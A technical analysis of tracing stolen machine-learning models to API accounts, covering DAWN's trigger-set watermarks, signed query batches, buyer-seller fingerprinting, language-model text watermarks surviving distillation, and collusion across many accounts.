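Even the 0.01% in the top row is about one in 8,000, whereas DAWN's design allows 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ for each test.

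Whether customers' queries overlap this much depends on where the pictures come from. The PRADA attack generates most of its inputs, so they would almost never match another customer's. The KnockOff attack draws 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.28 million training pictures in the version most researchers use. A thief who picks at random uses about 8% of them, so another customer who draws on ImageNet is unlikely to be mistaken for the thief.

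The danger is greatest when only one small public dataset suits the task. The standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training pictures. At DAWN's rate for the digit classifier, anyone who sends them all receives about 256 altered answers, more than twice the 109 needed for a claim. If a researcher sends the whole collection to measure the API's accuracy and a thief sends it to train a surrogate, their accounts have identical trigger sets, so no test of the surrogate can show which account it came from.

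Near-duplicate pictures could add to the overlap. DAWN's optional mapping function is meant to give slightly different versions of a picture the same answer, so two customers with differently compressed copies of one stock photograph would often get the same wrong label.

DAWN's rule for several matching accounts makes this worse. Szyller and colleagues propose that the judge treat every account whose trigger set passes as a participant in the theft, so an honest customer with a large overlap would look like an accomplice.

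A better procedure would exclude the pictures that both accounts sent and compare only the rest. In the Caltech case, the surrogate should match about 93.5% of the thief's remaining pictures and almost none of the innocent customer's. This fails if the innocent customer has no remaining pictures, as in the digits example, but the judge would then know that the evidence can't distinguish the two accounts. The owner could also give each account different answers to the same picture, but two accounts could then find the altered answers by comparing what they received.

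### Proving that the account sent the queries

The judge's test connects the surrogate to a set of inputs and wrong labels. Only the owner's logs connect those inputs to an account, and the owner could falsify those logs. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that, without a further check, an accuser can just say that an input picture came from a customer.

DAWN's public board doesn't stop an owner from blaming the wrong account, because Szyller and colleagues don't include the account's name in what the owner hashes. An owner who finds that a stolen model came from a penniless student's account could present the same entry as a wealthy competitor's trigger set. Adding the account's name to the hash would stop the owner from changing it later, but the owner could still register the wrong name in the first place.

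The usual remedy is a digital signature. The customer signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. Liu and colleagues suggest signed queries as a defence against false claims. These would also give the judge evidence, independent of the owner's logs, of which account sent a picture.

Liu and colleagues consider signing each query separately too burdensome, and suggest that customers periodically sign a Merkle root instead. The customer's software hashes every query in a batch, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. The root depends on every query in the batch, so one signature covers them all. To prove later that a picture was in a batch of 100,000, the owner shows the picture and the 17 other hashes needed to recompute the root.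 For 27 trigger items, these hashes total about 15 kilobytes.

The computing burden therefore seems small. The organisational burden is probably larger, because every customer must have a key, keep it safe, and run software that calculates the root. Customers can't leave the calculation to the owner, who could add queries to the batch before they sign.

Signing in batches also lets a thief collect a batch of answers and never sign for it. The owner could limit the loss to one batch by refusing further service until the signature arrives. Smaller batches would reduce the loss further but require more signatures.

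Signatures offer little protection if the owner and an account holder work together. To support a false claim against an independent developer, the accomplice would send the pictures that fool other models and sign them like any other query. Liu and colleagues suggest deterring this by having the judge punish whoever signed such pictures instead of the suspect, but they admit that this may not always be realistic. The accomplice's account may belong to a shell company with nothing to lose. Unusual pictures also don't prove bad faith towards the developer, since a real thief using PRADA sends artificially altered pictures too.

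### Evidence the owner cannot fabricate

The owner can still frame a customer who signs every query, though in a subtler way. The owner knows the signed queries and the answers DAWN returned, and so can train a surrogate model on them and release it anonymously. The surrogate would carry the customer's watermark, and the signatures on the queries would be genuine.

Sellers of digital pictures and films faced the same problem in the 1990s. To trace illegal copies, a seller would put a slightly different mark into each buyer's file. The literature on these schemes calls the mark a fingerprint, although the seller inserts it deliberately. *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Waidner, 1997) calls a scheme symmetric when the seller also knows the marked file. With a symmetric scheme, the seller can tell who leaked the file but can't convince anyone else, because the seller could have made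 the illegal copy. A later paper, *An efficient and anonymous buyer-seller watermarking protocol*, calls this the customer's right problem.

In asymmetric fingerprinting, which dates from 1996, only the buyer sees the marked file. The buyer and seller create it together, and the buyer contributes a secret that the seller doesn't learn. If the file later turns up in public, the seller can extract proof of who bought it. The seller couldn't have produced this proof without the buyer's copy, so it shows that the copy left the buyer's possession.

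*A buyer-seller watermarking protocol* (Memon and Wong, 2001) uses encryption to keep the seller from seeing the buyer's finished picture. A trusted authority creates a watermark and encrypts it with the buyer's public key. The seller rearranges the encrypted watermark and adds it to an encrypted version of the picture, using a kind of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Only the buyer can decrypt the result, but the buyer can't subtract the watermark without knowing how the seller rearranged it. Beforehand, the seller also adds an ordinary mark of their own to identify whom to accuse when a copy appears.

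Some of these protocols require the accused buyer to take part in the trial and reveal secrets, which is a problem if the buyer has forgotten a password or died. Pfitzmann and Waidner therefore designed a scheme in which the seller's evidence is enough to prove the case. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi pursued the same aim for a more efficient scheme, based on digital coins, in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation* (2000).

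Pfitzmann and Waidner's scheme also hides honest buyers' names. A buyer registers a pseudonym with a centre such as a bank, and signs a statement accepting responsibility for it. For each purchase, the buyer signs a description of the sale under the pseudonym and hides the signature in the file. The buyer then proves mathematically to the seller that the signature is valid, without revealing it. If the file leaks, the seller extracts the signature and asks the centre for the name behind the pseudonym. If the centre refuses, the seller can take the evidence to an arbiter. An API provider could use a similar scheme for customers who want to stay anonymous.

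These schemes had practical problems from the start. Pfitzmann and Waidner regarded their constructions mainly as proof that such schemes can exist. *Cryptanalysis of Two Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* calls Pfitzmann and Sadeghi's method impractical because it needs very long codes.

Applying the idea to an API would be harder than applying it to a picture. DAWN is symmetric because the owner's key determines every wrong label. In an asymmetric version, some labels would have to depend on a secret held by the customer, and the owner would have to calculate the answers without being able to read them. The customer couldn't know which answers were wrong either, or a thief could discard them. The owner would still need ordinary trigger items to recognise a copy, so customers would receive more wrong answers. A picture seller performs the encrypted arithmetic once per sale, but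 an API owner would have to perform it for every query.

This extra protection seems excessive for most providers. To frame a customer by training a surrogate, an owner has to release a working copy of its own product. Falsifying a log entry would be easier, but signed batches already prevent that. The extra protection makes sense only for customers with strong reasons to distrust the owner.

### From an account to a culprit

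Even proof that an account sent the queries doesn't show who trained the surrogate. Szyller and colleagues suggest that providers require a verified phone number or credit card, mainly to make it harder to open many accounts. Either may identify the person who opened the account, but someone else may have sent the queries or used the answers.

With a fixed threshold, an ownership claim can fail despite overwhelming evidence of copying if the API account belongs to a reseller. Suppose a company forwards a million photographs to the API on behalf of many customers, and one of them trains a surrogate on 100,000 of the answers. The company's trigger set has about 270 items, but the surrogate has learned from only about 27 of them. It matches roughly 26 in all, just under 10%, so the claim fails at e = 0.5. Yet under DAWN's formula, an unrelated model would match 26 or more with a probability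 of about 10⁻²⁷.

Lowering the threshold would link the surrogate to the reseller, but it would also give the same result for an honest customer if a tenth of their pictures happened to match the thief's. Even after identifying the reseller, the owner would need the reseller's records to find the right customer, and a reseller who profits from anonymity may not have kept them.

Anyone who has an API key can use it, and a thief who finds one on a company's server may find the signing key there too. The signatures would then be valid even though the company never made the queries. Dates can help, but they may not settle who made the queries. If the surrogate matches only trigger items from June onwards, somebody may have stolen the key in June, as the company claims, or the company may have decided in June to copy the model. Keeping the signing key on a separate device would make theft harder,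 but many customers would find it inconvenient.

Asymmetric fingerprinting doesn't solve this either. Pfitzmann and Waidner's guarantee that an honest buyer won't be convicted holds only if the buyer keeps the purchased file secret. They expect a real trial to consider whether someone stole the file, which no cryptographic proof can settle.

A customer can also give the answers away. A researcher might publish 100,000 photographs with the API's labels as a dataset, and a company might train a model on it without opening an account. The surrogate then carries the researcher's mark at full strength. The link is correct by the wording of W4, since the researcher's queries did train the model. If ten companies use the dataset, all ten surrogates link to the same researcher.

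The owner can check for this by searching public datasets for the trigger pictures with their wrong labels. Finding them would largely clear the researcher of training the surrogate, but also make the company harder to pursue, because the company never accepted the API's terms. The researcher would have broken those terms only if they forbid publishing the API's answers, not just training on them.

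## Account-specific marks in language-model text

DAWN traces a surrogate to an account through the wrong labels in that account's answers, but a language model's answers have no labels to swap. A deliberate error in a contract summary or a piece of code could do real damage. It would also make poor evidence, because a surrogate that had learned the error could reword it or never produce it.

Owners of language models mark text through the choice between words that would work about equally well. They use a secret key to make some of these words slightly more likely, then test for the mark by adding up thousands of such choices. Language models pick words partly at random, so customers expect different answers to the same question, and the owner can give each account its own key. DAWN, by contrast, couldn't give accounts different labels for the same photograph without exposing the altered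 ones.

Work on distillation calls the original model the teacher and the surrogate the student.

### Green tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known way to mark this draw:

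1. A keyed hash of the last few tokens, called the window, seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator selects a share γ of the vocabulary as "green" for this position.
3. The owner's software adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

For example, "delicious" may be green and "tasty" not green after "The soup was", but the reverse may be true after other words. With δ = 3, the odds of a green token against a non-green one rise about twentyfold. A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have chosen.

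Anyone with the key can work out which tokens in a text are green, without access to the model. If G of T tokens are green, the test computes the z-score, which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ)).

Unmarked text has about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a text's count exceeds that. Text generated by a marked model has a high z. A student model trained on such text picks up only some of the preference for green tokens. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), z fell from about 20 in the teacher's text to about 6 in the student's, still above the threshold of 4.

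### How much text a test needs

Suppose γ is 0.25 and 27% of the tokens in a suspect's answers are green. For 10,000 tokens, or about 50 answers of 200 tokens each, z is (2,700 − 2,500)/43.3, or about 4.6. An innocent model scores that high about twice in a million tests. Such a score is good evidence against one account that the owner already suspects.

A search through a million accounts, each with its own key, needs a stricter test, since about two innocent accounts would pass this one. To keep the overall chance of a false match at one in a million, the chance in each test must be 10⁻¹², which requires a z of about 7 and some 23,000 tokens. With that many tokens, a true copy still falls below the threshold half the time, because its number of green tokens also varies by chance. About 42,000 tokens give it a 99% chance of passing. The owner can score the same answers with every key, so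 the search takes no further queries, unlike DAWN's.

The amount of text needed depends heavily on how much of the preference for green tokens the student has learned. If only 26% of the student's tokens are green, the amount needed rises from 23,000 tokens to 93,000.

The formula assumes that tokens are independent draws, each green with probability γ if the model has learned nothing from marked text. Repetition breaks this assumption because the same words always produce the same green list, so a stock phrase that appears 50 times counts as 50 pieces of evidence instead of one. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each combination of window and token only once. This was not enough, because the test prompted the suspect's model with marked text and the model repeated parts of it. Models that had never trained on marked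 text still got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. A p-value is the chance that an innocent model would score at least this high, so a valid test should average about 0.5 on such models. When the paper also excluded windows that appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42.

Using the normal approximation causes a smaller error. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score gives more false positives than expected. In the 23,000-token example, the exact binomial probability of a false positive is about one and a half times the normal estimate. Sander and colleagues use the exact calculation, which takes no extra effort.

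If the tokens are independent, this test has a firmer basis than DAWN's, which relies on an assumption about innocent models that a dishonest accuser can make false. The randomness in this test comes from the key, so a model that has had no contact with the key produces green tokens at the rate γ on average, regardless of which tokens it tends to generate.

This holds only if the accuser did not choose the key or the evidence after seeing the suspect's answers. Suppose an accuser collects many 200-token answers from an innocent model and discards the half with the fewest green tokens. About 27.4% of the tokens in the remaining answers are green, more than in the example above. The judge should therefore choose the prompts and score every answer.

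### Transfer from teacher to student

Sander and colleagues call a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on marked text shows traces of it. Their teacher model, Llama-2-chat-7B, generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They set γ to 0.25, δ to 3 and the window to two tokens, and fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table shows the share of marked training data and the test's p-value in each case.

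| What the owner has | Access to the student's probabilities | Access only through an API |
|---|---|---|
| The texts the student trained on | 1% marked: below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked: below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Only similar texts | 5% marked: below 10⁻⁵ | 10% marked: below 10⁻⁵ |

The top row applies to an owner who suspects a particular account and has kept the answers it received. Sander and colleagues consider the bottom row more realistic, since a copier may use other people's accounts to hide.

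The bottom right case is also the weakest. Its test scored 600,000 tokens and gave a p-value of 10⁻⁵, which means that only about 25.24% of them were green. At that rate, reaching 10⁻¹² would take about 1.6 million scored tokens, but more text may not help by then, because Sander and colleagues found that p-values level off beyond a certain amount. The 27% in the worked example fits a student whose training data is all marked. A test of such a student on 30,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to 26.6% green tokens if γ was again 0.25.

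Marking the data hardly changed the student's ability. Its average score over four benchmarks was 15.7 with fully marked data and 15.8 with unmarked data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 31.0% with fully marked data and 33.6% with unmarked data. The mark probably didn't cause this difference, because the student scored 35.0% when half the data was marked.

The mark was easier to detect when the copier mixed the marked text with human writing than with unmarked text from the same teacher. With 10% marked data, the p-value was about 10⁻³² with human writing and 10⁻¹⁵ with the teacher's unmarked text. Sander and colleagues suspect that human writing shares fewer phrases with the marked text and so overwrites less of what the student learned from that text. The mark was also easier to detect in the language of the marked text. A student trained on marked English gave a p-value below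 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but only between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages.

Longer windows make a mark harder to learn, because any given window appears less often in the training data. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-7b on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from GLM-4-9b-chat, then tested Llama-7b's output a million tokens at a time. The green-list mark gave a p-value of 10⁻²³ with a window of two preceding tokens, but 0.14 with a window of three, which is too high to count as evidence of the mark.

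They also tested SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark for its Gemini chatbots. It belongs to a family of marks called distortion-free, which change where the randomness comes from but not how likely each word is. The simplest of these, Gumbel-max, uses the key and the window to give every candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, and selects the token with the largest

R_v^(1/p_v),

where p_v is the probability the model gives it. Averaged over keys, each token still wins with probability p_v, but the winners tend to have high numbers. To test a text, one adds up −ln(1 − R) over its tokens. Unmarked text averages 1 per token and marked text more. SynthID-Text reaches a similar result with knock-out rounds between candidate tokens. In Pan and colleagues' tests, its mark was easy to find in the student with a window of one token and undetectable with two.

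A distortion-free mark with a longer window can still pass through distillation. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and its own variant, also called TextSeal, using windows of three tokens. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, learned from about 2,000 to 2,400 worked mathematics solutions from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. All three marks were clearly detectable after distillation, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal. On school mathematics problems, the students' scores rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80% with marked data, and to 75.5% with unmarked data.

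The two results are compatible because the tests differ so much. *TextSeal* ran the training texts through the student and examined its prediction at every position. Pan and colleagues had only answers to unrelated prompts. An owner who wants to trace an account through a rival's API should expect a result closer to Pan and colleagues', though keeping that account's texts would help.

### Paraphrasing and further training

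When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model a second time, on human conversations, the p-value of the watermark test rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is weaker evidence of the mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that student models lose the ability to write marked text after fine-tuning on normal text. These findings can both be true because a test that pools thousands of tokens detects traces too faint to show in a single answer.

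Paraphrasing the training data before training the student on it does more damage to the mark. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary paraphrasing program weakened the green-list mark with a one-token window, raising its detection p-value from 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷ on 30,000 tokens. The program erased the green-list mark with a two-token window and erased or nearly erased SynthID-Text.

A mark in word choice is weak protection against a copier who works to remove it. Removal methods that target the watermark left no convincing evidence of it in any setting, and the copier doesn't need the key or even the name of the scheme to use them. Some of these methods act on the training data and others on the trained student model. Those that act on the student also kept its benchmark results about as good as those of an untreated student. Giving each account its own key wouldn't prevent removal,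 because copiers can learn what they need from their own data.

### Marks designed for distillation

The green-list watermark was meant for recognising machine-written text, and its transfer to students is a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, make transfer the aim. Their "fingerprint" is a mark in the answers, so a watermark in the terms used here. The owner runs a small proxy model, a stand-in for the unknown student, alongside the teacher. Instead of a constant δ, each token's logit changes in proportion to

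q × (g − L),

where q is the probability the proxy gives the token, g is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens. The push is therefore strongest for green tokens the proxy finds likely. Xu and colleagues derive this as an estimate of which tokens would most increase the student's preference for green.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 student models on marked school mathematics solutions and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest case, the owner has only API access, lacks the training texts and uses a proxy from a different model family than the student. The new mark identified 55% of the marked students without flagging any of the unmarked ones, and the ordinary green-list mark identified 24%. The teacher's accuracy was 67% with the new mark and 66% with the green-list mark, much lower than the roughly 80% it kept under weaker settings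 of both marks. Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only streams of requests that look like extraction, so that most customers get normal answers. The student may then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and detection gets worse as the marked share falls.

No false alarms among 100 controls shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. For smaller error rates the owner has to rely on mathematics, and Xu and colleagues use a cautious bound:

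p ≤ exp(−2n × (g_obs − γ)²),

where n is the number of scored tokens and g_obs the green share. For 10,000 tokens with 27% green and γ = 0.25, it gives 3 in 10,000, compared with 2 in a million from the z-score. A search through a million accounts would take about 35,000 tokens instead of 23,000.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, leave the watermark unchanged and improve the test. Counting tokens works only where the student's text repeats windows from its training data, and it fails when the teacher almost always picks its most likely word. Their method looks for a more general influence of the key:

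1. The owner has the teacher answer a set of prompts with the claimed key, and again with each of many decoy keys that no customer ever received text from.
2. For each set of answers, the owner calculates how training on them would change the parameters of a small fixed model. The suspect's answers to separate prompts get the same treatment.
3. The owner removes the directions of change that unmarked models also produce, which mostly reflect the task.
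4. The owner compares what remains for the suspect with what remains for each key, and ranks the keys by similarity.

If b of M decoy keys score at least as high as the claimed key, the p-value is (1 + b)/(M + 1). With 999 decoys, a claimed key that outscores all of them gets a p-value of 0.001.

Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 student models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of students with the shortest window, compared with 29% for token counting. With the longest window, it detected 45%, compared with 1.3% for token counting. Compressing the student or training it further with reinforcement learning didn't prevent detection, but continued training on unmarked text weakened it.

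The test shows that the influence comes from one particular key, which is what tracing an account requires. Searching through accounts would be difficult, though, because one key in any ranking of a million comes first even if the suspect copied nothing. To show that the top rank isn't due to chance, the owner would need far more decoys, each with its own batch of teacher text.

Other marks don't depend on word choice. *Asking Back* (2026) gives the teacher model a distinctive way of interacting with users, which paraphrasing should disturb less. Across 63 student models, the habit carried over at 89% of the teacher's level in Gemma models, 81% in OLMo and 45% in Qwen. Paraphrasing still weakened the habit, by very different amounts in different model families.

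In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student model writes its own answers, and the owner's model returns only scores, not text. The owner raises or lowers the score of good answers by 5% of the scale, depending on whether they show registered preferences, such as one of two styles of quotation mark or one of two ways to solve a problem. All eight marked students in the final test exceeded the threshold for a 1% error rate, and none of 40 unrelated models did. The joint experiments used four two-way preferences, so a mark of this size can distinguish at most 16 accounts.

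### One key per account or one shared key

An owner can give each account its own key, or use one key for all accounts and hide an account number in the text. Twenty bits are enough to number a million accounts.

If each account has its own key, the owner has to score the suspect's text once per account, which *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes as computationally demanding. For 42,000 tokens and a million keys, the owner computes 42 billion keyed hashes. At three million hashes a second, this takes about four hours, which is tolerable for one lawsuit but slow for routine checks on many models.

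Using a separate key for each account also suits a public registry, because the owner can post a hash of the key and the account's name before the account sends its first query, which isn't possible with DAWN's trigger sets.

MPAC, which Sander and colleagues tested in 2024, uses a shared key to embed a number in the text. It writes the number in digits from 0 to 3, so 20 bits take ten digits. At each position, the keyed hash selects one digit and divides the vocabulary into four sets, and the model favours the set that stands for that digit's value. To read a digit, the owner finds the set whose tokens occur most often at the positions where the hash selected that digit. The owner scores the text only once, however many accounts there are.

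This takes more text, because each digit gets only a tenth of the tokens. Suppose again that the student picks from the favoured set 27% of the time, and from each of the other three about 24.3% of the time. Reading all ten digits correctly with 99% probability then takes about 83,000 tokens, twice as many as with separate keys. An error-correcting code could narrow the gap.

| | One key per account | One shared key with a 20-bit number |
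|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed for 99% success | About 42,000 | About 83,000 |
| Times the owner scores the text | A million | Once |
| Result for an unmarked model | Almost always no match | Always some number |

The last row shows a danger to honest customers. If every 20-bit number belongs to an account, misreading even one digit identifies an innocent customer. With 32 bits, only about one number in 4,300 would be in use, but longer numbers are harder to read. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that using the same mark to detect marked text and identify the user causes more false detections as the number of users grows. Fu and Russell instead embed a separate mark for each purpose.

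*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) also separates detection from tracing and notes that detection may need much less text. In the running example, a single shared key needs about 10,600 tokens for a one-in-a-million chance of error. An owner could first establish that the model is a copy and collect more text only if it is. However, the two marks have to share the same word choices, so each is probably weaker than it would be alone.

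Newer designs recover long numbers more reliably. The scheme in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) encodes every bit at every token instead of dividing the tokens among the bits. It was more accurate than eight other schemes for numbers of up to 64 bits, and it reports a confidence for each bit, so a judge could see which parts of an account number are doubtful. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), a survey, warns that marks that encode a number can harm the text more than marks that are only present or absent.

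### Evidence of copying and evidence of the account

Most experiments on student models use one key and test only whether the student learned from marked text. Experiments on identifying users mostly examine text that the marked model wrote itself.

| Work | Material tested | Shows that a student is a copy | Identifies an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues, main tests | Students | Yes | No |
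| Sander and colleagues, MPAC test | Students | Yes | Partly: reads messages of 8 to 32 bits |
| Pan and colleagues | Students | Yes, unless the copier removes the mark | No |
| *TextSeal* | Students | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Students | Yes, for about half in the hardest setting | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Students | Yes | Not tested, but separates one key from decoys |
| *Three Bricks* | The model's own text | No | Yes, for half the texts among 100,000 users |

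The MPAC test comes closest to tracing a student to an account. Sander and colleagues hid messages of 8, 16 and 32 bits in the training data and recovered them from the student's answers through an API. Recovery was more accurate with more marked data and less accurate with longer messages. They suggest that a message could identify a user. But they assumed that the owner had the training texts, and an 8-bit message can distinguish only 256 accounts.

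If all accounts share one key and the marks carry no account number, the owner might still be able to identify the account from its logs. Sander and colleagues tested a student model whose training data was 5% marked text, using collections of text that only partly overlapped with that data. The p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on 0.1% of the collection, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on 10%. An owner could run the same test on each account's stored answers and look for the account with by far the strongest result. Nobody seems to have tried this on real accounts. The owner would need the student's probabilities, and the judge would have to trust the owner's logs.

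The watermark that Anthropic began adding to new Claude models in August 2026 doesn't identify accounts. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, introduced to comply with the EU's AI Act, and says that nobody can use it to trace text to a person, an organisation or a chat. The watermark might help to show that a student model learned from Claude, but identifying the account would require other evidence.

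Leaving accounts out also protects customers' anonymity. People publish and forward much of the text they get from a language model. If every account had its own key, the model's owner could trace a long enough anonymous blog post or leaked memo to the account that produced it, even if that customer had never copied a model.

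## Extraction spread over many accounts

Tracing a copy is easiest when one account supplied most of the surrogate's training data. A thief can avoid relying on one account by dividing the queries among many and pooling the answers. The accounts may belong to several people who cooperate, or to one person who opened them all under false names (Sybil accounts). In both cases, DAWN's collusion requirement, X3, is that the mark must stay in the surrogate, stay hidden, and still be traceable to the accounts that took part.

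### DAWN's argument

Szyller and colleagues argue for X3 but do not test it with an experiment. Whether DAWN alters an answer depends only on the input and the owner's key, not on which account sent the query. If 35 accounts send 100,000 photographs between them, they get the same answers that one account would have got, including the same 27 or so wrong ones. The thief then trains the same surrogate, which memorises the same wrong labels, so splitting the queries makes the mark no easier to remove or notice.

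This much follows from DAWN's design and hardly needs testing. The argument about tracing is weaker. Each account now holds only part of the trigger set, and the judge tests each part separately. Szyller and colleagues argue that each part is as likely to pass as the whole set, so the judge can name every account whose part passes.

The surrogate matches the same share of each part on average, but a small part gives a much less reliable verdict. The small CIFAR-10 surrogate reproduced the wrong labels for 71% of its trigger set. With the 109 items that DAWN's design calls for, such a surrogate passes the 50% threshold almost every time. An account with only five items goes undetected about one time in seven. Because there are only ten classes, an unrelated account's five items also pass by chance about one time in 117, so a judge who tested a million such accounts would name more than 8,000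 innocent customers.

### How splitting thins the evidence

To keep the same reliability, the owner must give each colluder a full-sized trigger set, so the share of altered answers grows in proportion to the number of colluders. For the Caltech-256 classifier, an extraction takes 100,000 queries and each account needs 27 trigger items. If 35 colluders split the queries equally, the owner needs 35 × 27 = 945 altered answers, or 0.945% of the total. Szyller and colleagues use this example and note that the loss of utility stays below 1%.

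With more than about 3,700 accounts, each sends fewer than 27 queries, so the owner can't collect enough trigger items even by altering every answer.

Caltech-256 is the most favourable of DAWN's six classifiers. The same calculation for all of them, using the query counts and trigger-set sizes that Szyller and colleagues list, gives:

| Classifier | Altered answers needed for 35 colluders | Most colluders if 1% of answers are altered | Most colluders if all answers are altered |
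|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14.9% | 2 | 234 |
| Traffic signs, small network | 6.4% | 5 | 542 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 2.4% | 14 | 1,467 |
| Traffic signs, large network | 1.6% | 21 | 2,127 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 3.8% | 9 | 917 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.9% | 37 | 3,703 |

These limits are optimistic because the number of altered answers varies by chance. If 35 accounts receive an average of 27 trigger items each, about half receive fewer.

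The judge could accept weaker evidence. For the Caltech classifier, 13 items per account would keep the chance of naming any unrelated account below one in a million, even with a million accounts to test. This standard is reasonable for most disputes, but it only roughly doubles the number of colluders the owner can trace.

A surrogate can probably memorise this many wrong answers. In one robustness test, Szyller and colleagues trained a network on the 23,703 Caltech training pictures with 250 wrong labels, slightly over 1%. It finished with a watermark accuracy of 94% and classified 73% of ordinary test pictures correctly. But honest customers also get 35 times as many wrong answers, even if nobody ever steals the model. The owner has to choose the rate before the extraction starts, without knowing how many accounts will take part.

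If the owner keeps the original rate of 0.027%, the 35 accounts have about 27 trigger items in total. Around 16 accounts have none, and most of the others have one or two.

### Testing the accounts together

The surrogate still contains the wrong labels from all the thief's accounts, so the owner can combine the trigger sets of many accounts and test them as one. Suppose the model has 256 classes and the combined set has 1,000 items, a tenth of them from the thief's accounts. A surrogate that memorised those items matches about 100, plus three or four others by chance. A model that wasn't copied should match about four. Under DAWN's formula for chance matches, the probability that it would reach 100 is below 10⁻¹⁰².

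Such a claim fails at DAWN's usual threshold, which requires half the items to match. The judge instead has to compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

The pooled test can prove copying but can't identify who did it. If all 1,000 items came from different accounts, about 103 accounts have a matching item, and three or four of these are probably innocent, but the test can't show which. The result might justify asking all 103 customers for identification, but it wouldn't prove that any particular one took part.

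The test can still work when the thief's share of the pool is much smaller than a tenth. DAWN's usual rate produces 5,000 items from about 18.5 million queries. If only 27 of those items came from the thief, the surrogate matches about 46, where luck alone would give about 20. An innocent model would match that many about twice in ten million tests. The owner can therefore include a lot of innocent traffic, but not all of it. A million customers who each send 1,000 queries produce 270,000 trigger items. An innocent model matches about 1,050 of these, give or take 32, so another 27 matches would go unnoticed.

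Dropping the 50% threshold also removes a safety margin. DAWN's formula assumes that an innocent model agrees with each wrong label one time in 256, which is doubtful because the wrong label is often the original model's second choice. An innocent model that agreed one time in ten would match 100 of the 1,000 items, and under the formula this would count as practically certain proof of copying. At e = 0.5, the same model would match far too few items to be judged a copy. Before relying on a pooled test, the judge should run the items on several independently trained models to see how many they match.

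The choice of which accounts to pool matters even more than the formula. If a million accounts had one item each, an owner could test every item in private, pool only the nearly 4,000 that an innocent model matches by chance, and show the judge a perfect score.

If the owner may pool any accounts, DAWN's correction for the number of tests has to count every possible group, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 35 accounts from a million. After that correction, even a probability of 10⁻¹⁰² would no longer be evidence. If the owner instead chooses 1,000 candidate groups before querying the suspect's model, the correction is only a factor of 1,000, and the evidence is still overwhelming. The owner could register the list of accounts in each group on DAWN's public board, so that the judge can confirm its date.

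If an account has several trigger items, the owner could also use half of them to check whether the account is suspicious and save the other half for the judge. This doesn't help with accounts that have only one item.

### Identical or account-specific answers

If every customer gets the same answer to the same input, colluders find no differences when they compare answers. But the surrogate can then match an innocent customer who sent many of the same pictures as the thief.

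The owner could prevent these false matches by including the account number in the keyed hash. DAWN would then alter different pictures for each account, and the surrogate would match only the thief's trigger set, even if another customer had sent the same photographs.

A thief with two accounts could easily defeat this version. The thief sends each of the 100,000 photographs from both accounts and discards every photograph that gets two different labels. DAWN alters 0.027% of the answers to each account, so this removes about 54 photographs and practically every altered answer. An altered answer survives only if DAWN gives both accounts the same wrong label for the same photograph, which is unlikely to happen even once. With a third account, the thief can take the majority label and keep nearly all the photographs.

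Comparing answers doubles or triples the number of queries. Szyller and colleagues assume that copiers want to send few queries, but for anyone who already runs hundreds of accounts, the main obstacle is the price of the extra queries. Under the original design, those queries would reveal nothing.

For the same reason, the owner can't raise the share of altered answers only for suspicious accounts. A thief with one suspected and one unsuspected account would see where the two accounts' answers differ. Raising the share for every account at once is also detectable, because a thief who resends old photographs can see which answers have changed.

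As a compromise, the owner could give the same answers to all accounts that seem to belong to one operator, and different answers to other groups. The thief would then learn nothing by comparing answers within the group. But if the owner misses one of the thief's accounts, the thief can compare its answers with the rest. Tracing codes instead try to identify colluders who do compare their copies.

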